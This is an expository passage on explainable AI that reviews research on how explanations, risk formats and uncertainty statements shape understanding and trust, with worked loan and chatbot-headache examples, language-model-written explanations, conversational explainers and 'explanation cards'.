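This is a strong argument against measuring success by trust. Trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer, and it also rose when they only made the unfairness harder to see. A developer who chose the chart people trusted most would drop the exact values and keep the design that hid the bias.

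Participants also trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they thought it would lend to them, or when they agreed that it should not lend to them. That difference was larger than any effect in the table.

In the third experiment, the more complicated design concealed the bias. It showed extra charts when people moved the mouse over a feature, while the simpler one left out even the axes. Simplifying an explanation can therefore expose a fault as well as hide it, depending on what the designer removes.

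The study used one model with a familiar kind of bias, and subtler faults might produce a weaker effect. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it included sex or age. The questions about bias and trust also overlapped, since a person who says a model is unfair is unlikely to say they trust it.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found the opposite tendency, a weak positive correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. The two findings are compatible, because understanding a sound model could well increase trust in it. But Atf and Lewis counted both trust based on all the relevant information and trust produced by a selective presentation, so their average does not show how much of the trust was justified.

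People may trust an output without reading the explanation closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes experiments in which participants often paid little attention to the explanations' content, especially when the AI system agreed with them. Those without experience of AI were easily persuaded to abandon a correct answer for a misleading suggestion.

An explanation can also distract from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that when advice came with an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. They valued the explanations, but did not accept significantly more or less of the advice. It would be better to measure whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice than to measure how much they trust it.

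### When does an omission matter?

A defender of simple explanations can reply that every explanation leaves something out. Even a complete printout of the model would omit the training data and the reasons for the bank's 15 percent limit. The useful test is whether the missing information would change the conclusion this reader needs to draw.

A simple explanation can hide details that matter for some questions but not others. The table used by Chromik and colleagues left out any effect smaller than one percentage point. That does no harm to a lender who wants to know the main reason for a high risk estimate. But it could badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses gender at all, because the table would omit an effect of 0.9 points.

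The same test works for uncertainty. Suppose the bank updates its model every few months, and each update can raise or lower an applicant's estimated risk by up to 3 points. The refused applicant wants to apply again after the next update. A longer loan would mean lower monthly payments, but a second refusal would damage the applicant's credit record.

| Loan length | Estimated risk now | Possible range after the update | Result with a limit of 15% |
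|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10% | 7% to 13% | Approved throughout the range |
| 24 months | 14% | 11% to 17% | Approved or refused |

If the applicant asks only whether an 18-month loan would be short enough, the bank can leave out the range. The answer is yes at both 7 and 13 percent, so including the range would only make the letter harder to read.

If the applicant asks for the longest loan the bank would approve, leaving out the range reverses the advice. Using single estimates, the bank would suggest 24 months, because 14 percent is below the limit. Using the range, it would suggest 18 months, because the longer loan could lead to another refusal. The uncertainty is 3 points in both cases, but the range crosses the limit only in the second. If a refusal would do the applicant no harm, 24 months might still be worth trying, so the bank also has to know the consequences of a mistake.

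Only someone who has the missing information can apply the test, and that is usually the organisation whose decision is in question.

The bank could add a second explanation that corrects the most likely misunderstanding of its letter. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose this approach in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, arguing that a list of everything an explanation does not cover would overwhelm people. In their example, a person's heart attack risk depends most on cholesterol. A feature attribution could lead that person to think that lowering cholesterol is enough, when the smallest change that would alter the prediction is lower blood pressure together with more exercise. Showing only that change could create the opposite mistake, by suggesting that cholesterol matters less. They recommend showing both, but have not yet tested whether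 people misunderstand the pair less often than either explanation alone.

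## How can a statistical difference be explained in plain terms?

A writer can prevent some misunderstandings just by wording a result better. Most research on wording comes from medicine, where patients have to compare risks and doctors have to interpret test results.

### Counts instead of probabilities

A common recommendation is to use natural frequencies, which *How general is the natural frequency effect?* defines as pairs of whole numbers in the form "a out of b". Researchers often test them with problems like this one. Of the women who have a certain scan, 1 percent have breast cancer. The scan detects 80 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. How likely is a woman with a positive scan to have cancer?

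Counts make the calculation easier. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive scan. About 95 of the 990 women without cancer also have a positive scan. So of the roughly 103 women with a positive scan, 8 have cancer, or about 8 percent.

In experiments from 1995, 48 percent of participants solved Bayesian reasoning problems when the information was given as counts, and 22 percent when it was given as probabilities, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled twenty years of research and found lower averages, which *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* reports as 24 percent with counts and 4 percent with probabilities. Many people still fail with counts, partly because they convert them back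 into probabilities.

*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a much larger improvement among 160 gynaecologists. Only 21 percent solved the problem with probabilities, but 87 percent solved it after learning to convert probabilities into counts. The training may account for much of the improvement. In an experiment with 342 college students, counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

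The chatbot example needs no such calculation, since the reader only has to compare 60 with 45. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found mostly weak evidence on comparisons of this kind, but strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates per 10, 100 or 1,000 than from rates in the form "1 in X". In that form, the chatbot recommends a doctor in 1 in 1.7 answers with "severe" and 1 in 2.2 without it, so the larger number means the lower rate. Studies that compared simple counts with percentages were inconclusive.

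The best reason to write "60 of 100" may be that the writer then has to say what the 100 are. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of medical decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it does not name a group. It prefers "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which gives the group and the time span.

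People notice when this information is missing. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) asked 15 people to explore a screen showing a model's estimate of diabetes risk. Some could not tell whether the percentage was the chance of having diabetes now or of getting it later, and one asked whether it covered the next ten years or a lifetime. In the headache example, "60 percent should see a doctor" would suggest that 60 percent of people with severe headaches need one, although the analyst counted answers rather than patients.

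### The size of a difference and its uncertainty

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, gives the example of a drug that lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10 to 5 percent. A leaflet could truthfully say that the drug halves the risk, that 5 fewer people in 100 have a fracture, or that 20 people must take the drug to prevent one fracture. Similarly, one could say that the word "severe" makes the chatbot recommend a doctor a third more often, in 15 more answers out of 100, or in one more answer out of about seven.

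In medical studies, people judged effects more accurately from differences in percentage points than from relative changes, and relative changes seemed more likely to persuade them to accept a treatment. Telling people how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit reduced their understanding. These findings support describing a difference between AI outputs in a form such as "15 more answers out of 100".

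Leaving out the numbers would be worse. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that people who read only verbal descriptions of side effect frequency overestimated it compared with people who also saw numbers. The difference was largest for rare side effects.

Some effects have no natural unit to count. In the meta-analysis of AI advice, explanations had an effect size of 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone, which means little to most readers. Cohen's U3 converts an effect size into the share of one group that scores above the average of the other. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.09 means that about 54 in 100 people with explanations would score above the average person without them, compared with 50 if explanations had no effect. *Beyond Reporting Statistical Significance*, by Hanel and Mehler, describes three studies with 652 participants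 in total. In these studies, 69 percent found U3 more informative than the number of standard deviations, and 15 percent found it less informative. These ratings do not show that readers understood U3 correctly.

Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, found that people who read about a difference between averages often overestimated how well a treatment worked, and that adding a confidence interval could make this worse. Readers probably take a narrow interval to describe individuals, although it only describes how precisely researchers know the average. Telling readers how much individual results vary reduced the problem. An analogy with a familiar difference, such as the difference in height between people of two ages, also helped and could work as well as a precise statistic. Counts of answers partly avoid the problem, because readers can see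 from "60 of 100" that 40 answers did not recommend a doctor.

Organisations sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five studies in which numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, while explicit verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it somewhat more. Readers did not notice the uncertainty when the text only said "about" or "estimated".

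Other evidence suggests that giving a range can lower trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups about breast cancer screening. A confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while more-educated women generally wanted it included. A writer who expects both kinds of reader could put the range in a separate sentence.

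### One result at three levels

For someone who wants to know whether to mention that a headache is severe, the analyst could write one sentence:

"The chatbot recommended seeing a doctor in 60 of 100 answers when the message called the headache severe, and in 45 of 100 when it did not."

This leaves out how much of the gap could be due to chance, whether a harmless change of wording would have had the same effect, and which share reflects better medical advice.

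A journalist comparing several chatbots needs to know how firm the figure is, so the analyst could add:

"We collected only 100 answers to each message, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percentage points."

The reader now knows that the word might make almost no difference or a very large one. The sentence still leaves out the 95 percent confidence level, and it accounts only for chance variation between answers. It does not account for the possibility that the company will update the chatbot next month, or that the word has a different effect in a message about back pain.

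An auditor needs enough detail to check the result:

"The chatbot recommended a doctor in 60 of 100 answers when the message included 'severe' and in 45 of 100 when it didn't. The rate with 'severe' was 15 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 29), and the odds ratio was 1.83 (1.05 to 3.21). The two-sided p-value was 0.03 by normal approximation and just under 0.05 by exact test. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.011 (natural logarithm). The attached files contain both messages, all 200 answers, the chatbot's version and settings, the dates, the rule for sorting answers, and the results for harmless rewordings."

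Even this explanation leaves out why the word has an effect. It also cannot show whether a doctor should see 45, 60 or all of 100 people who send such a message, which is a medical question.

The sentence for the public can leave out the range only if including it would not change the sentence's meaning. The table shows what happens when the shares stay at 60 and 45 percent but the number of answers changes.

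| Answers per message | First sentence | Plausible range for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% against 45% | 16 points lower to 46 points higher |
| 100 | 60% against 45% | 1 to 29 points higher |
| 1,000 | 60% against 45% | 11 to 19 points higher |

With 20 answers per message, the test could not rule out that the word makes the chatbot less likely to recommend a doctor. The first sentence would then be misleading on its own, so the analyst should tell every reader that the test could not settle the question.

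### Letting a language model write the text

An analyst can write three versions of one result by hand, but a hospital or bank would need them for thousands of outputs. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) had a language model write the explanations. Their software calculates SHAP values, draws a chart and sends both to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It can also send descriptions of the features, the purpose of the model being explained, and whether the reader is an expert.

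ContextualSHAP tested its method on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated, from 1 to 5, how understandable they found three versions of an explanation: a SHAP chart alone, the chart with text GPT wrote without the background information ContextualSHAP uses, and the chart with ContextualSHAP's text.

| Version | Five laypeople | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|
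| Chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with ContextualSHAP text | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The laypeople's average more than doubled, but only to slightly above the middle of the scale. They rated the ContextualSHAP version 2.6 for relevance to their knowledge and background. The doctors already understood the chart fairly well and wanted shorter text. Seven people are far too few to estimate how large these differences are, and none of them took a comprehension test.

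The generated text also included medical interpretations that did not come from the SHAP values. For one patient, a liver enzyme called GGT had a SHAP value of +0.20. GPT added that the enzyme level might point to liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". A patient might mistake this for a reason behind the model's output, or for a diagnosis. In early trials, GPT also confused the model's average output with its output for the patient, so the developers added definitions of the chart's symbols to their instructions.

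Fixed templates avoid such inventions. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used a template that states the model's output, lists the features that support it in order of importance, and then lists those that count against it. The template describes each number relative to the average, for example as "above average". They also trained a version of each model on features that people had rated as easy to understand.

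Participants preferred explanations with the easier features more often than chance would predict when they saw explanations from both versions side by side, but the difference was not statistically significant when they rated explanations separately. Using a template prevents invented causes, but "above average" doesn't specify an amount, and a template can't cover questions that its author did not expect.

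### Asking questions

A conversation could handle such questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested this with 60 people who had never been involved in explainable AI research. The participants looked at explanations of image classifiers, such as Grad-CAM heatmaps and SHAP values. Then a third questioned an ordinary chatbot, a third questioned a version of it trained to discuss explanations, and the rest reread the material for 15 minutes.

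Before and after this, participants tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. All three had given the same labels to five pictures, so only the explanations differed. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The table shows results averaged over the four kinds of explanation in the study.

| Group | Correct choices | Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | Trust in the explanations, from 1 to 7 |
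|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% → 47% | 4.2 → 4.1 | 4.1 → 4.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 46% → 54% | 3.9 → 4.7 | 4.1 → 4.4 |
| Trained chatbot | 46% → 67% | 3.9 → 5.2 | 4.1 → 5.0 |

The difference between the groups' gains in correct choices is unlikely to be due to chance. Rereading hardly helped, so the trained chatbot's advantage does not come from extra time with the material. However, the test was narrow. The researchers chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations, so participants could succeed by learning what a sensible explanation looks like. The watermark experiments showed that a highlighted area does not always reveal what a model has learned.

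Three annotators also checked a sample of 60 answers and judged about 83 percent of the trained chatbot's to be factually correct, compared with 72 percent of the ordinary chatbot's. So the chatbot that most increased people's trust in the explanations got about one answer in six wrong. Both chatbots were built on LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a person who needs to ask what a heatmap shows would still have trouble noticing a wrong answer.

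### Leaky explanations

Even correct answers may not clear up a misunderstanding. *Explanation Navigator* began with interviews of nine people without training in machine learning. They saw three explanations of why a model had given a credit card customer a low score: a chart of feature importance, a list of the smallest changes that would raise the score to a target, and curves showing how the score would change with each feature. The participants usually read each explanation correctly. But when a question went beyond what the explanation showed, they usually made up a rule instead of saying that they could not answer.

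All nine tried to judge a feature's importance from its curve. One reasoned that the on-time payment rate had affected the result most because its curve was steepest. This method fails for the hypothetical bank's applicant, whose estimated risk is 10 percent for a loan of 18 months, 14 percent for 24 months, 18 percent for 36 and 20 percent for 48. The curve is flattest near the 48 months that the applicant requested, yet loan length contributed most to the refusal when the bank compared the applicant with typical approved customers, a comparison that the curve does not include.

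The researchers call such explanations leaky, after "leaky abstractions" in software, which are simplifications that work until a programmer needs a detail they hide. An explanation leaks when readers need to know how it was produced to tell whether a conclusion follows. Whether it leaks depends on the question. The bank's curve is enough for an applicant who asks about a shorter loan, but it leaks when the applicant asks what counted most.

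Showing the nine participants all three explanations together did not reliably help, even though the three covered every question. People kept using their favourite and treated the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people why their first conclusion was unfounded.

The researchers then built a chatbot that follows four steps:

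1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that question.
3. If not, it explains why.
4. It shows a complementary explanation that can answer the question.

A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, but separate programs calculate the values and draw the charts. The developers wrote down in advance what each kind of explanation can and cannot show, so the language model does not have to work this out.

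They tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person studied either feature-importance charts or response curves for two example customers. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. A second could question a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third had the full system. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each customer. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new customers without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

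| Help before the test | Importance chart: answerable questions | Importance chart: unanswerable questions | Response curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also adds a complementary explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. Participants did better on both the unanswerable and the answerable questions. Choosing "cannot tell" more often would not explain this, because it would have lowered their scores on the answerable ones. Choosing it every time would have given a score of 60 percent overall. Users of the full system averaged 76 percent with importance charts and 72 percent with response curves, while people who had only the explanation averaged 49 and 40 percent.

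Participants did not have the chatbot during the test, so they could not look up the answers and must have learned something about the explanations themselves. However, they took the test immediately, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Even with the full system, they got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong. The online study had no group that received complementary explanations without hearing about the limits of the first explanation, so the evidence that people need to hear about the limits as well comes from the nine interviews.

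Customers outside an experiment might not ask ten questions. Someone who is sure that the steepest curve marks the main reason sees no need to ask whether it does. The bank could include the most important correction in its letter: "The length of the loan counted most against you. This does not tell you how much shorter it would need to be. For a 24-month loan, our current estimate would be 14 percent, below our limit of 15."

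Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation should add new information but overlap with the first enough for readers to connect the two. It may describe the model more broadly or more closely. They advise against pairing the smallest change that would reverse the decision to refuse one customer with a ranking of features across all customers, because readers may not see how the two relate.

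### Explanation cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) want providers to write down an explanation's limits before anyone asks, as they argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They imagine a bank that tells a 32-year-old applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions can be false for a complex model, and she has no way to find out.

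The provider can find out by testing the model around the suggested change. The advice is stable if

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u.

Here f(x) is the model's score for an applicant with features x, and t is the lowest score that leads to approval. The lists l and u give the lower and upper limits for each feature, and the suggested values lie between them. Günther and colleagues prove that such a what-if explanation gives reliable information about the model if and only if the advice is stable in this sense or also works for all applicants within some range of the original one.

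An explanation card states these limits in words. One example, for a simple model trained on German loan data from the 1970s, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. The card says this advice holds for any larger amount, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. It also says that housing and other loans make no difference, but that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision.

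A card for SHAP values is harder to write. Günther and colleagues designed one for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A chart of many patients' SHAP values for age may rise steadily, which suggests that the model would estimate a higher risk for an older patient. But in one of their examples, a patient's estimated risk fell as age increased, because changing the age also changed the contributions of other features. The card therefore adds two dotted lines that mark the largest and smallest changes in the estimate among 50 similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the chart to predict what a change in age would do.

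Günther and colleagues acknowledge that this card is more technical and hope that others will develop simpler ones. They have not yet tested whether either card reduces misunderstandings. Cards cannot list every limit without overwhelming readers. Unlike a chatbot, a card reaches people who would never ask a question, but its author has to guess which mistakes readers will make.

### Time, errors and control

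Generating the text costs little. A ContextualSHAP request took about 15 seconds and cost 1.7 cents, so 100,000 letters would cost about $1,700. Readers' time is a bigger constraint. In the *Explanation Navigator* study, participants needed an average of 10.1 minutes with only an explanation and 16.2 with the full system. The conversations in the study by Zhang and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes. A refused applicant may gladly spend that long, but a doctor with patients waiting cannot do so for every output.

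Most of the extra time came from using a chatbot at all. People whose chatbot only explained the limits took 15.7 minutes. Complementary explanations added half a minute and raised the share of correct answers to unanswerable questions by 16 to 26 percentage points.

An organisation can limit errors by having a program insert all the numbers and using a language model only for the wording. That would not have stopped GPT from mentioning alcohol, because the number beside the remark was correct. Someone still has to check the claims made about the numbers, or restrict the text to sentences that a person has approved.

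The organisation that gives the explanation usually decides what readers see first, and many will read nothing else. A company that wanted its chatbot to look cautious could truthfully write that the word "severe" makes it recommend a doctor a third more often, while a critic could just as truthfully write that 40 of 100 answers about a severe headache did not recommend one.

Explanation cards make the provider, rather than the reader, responsible for stating an explanation's limits, but they also let the provider choose which limits to mention. An auditor with access to the model can at least test the statements on a card, for example by checking whether applicants with more than 100 marks in savings are approved.

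Agreeing on the form of the first sentence before anyone knows the results would make selective wording harder. A regulator could require that sentence to give counts for both versions of a message and to include a warning whenever the plausible range for the difference includes zero. A company could not then choose the most flattering format for each result, although it could still choose which words to test.
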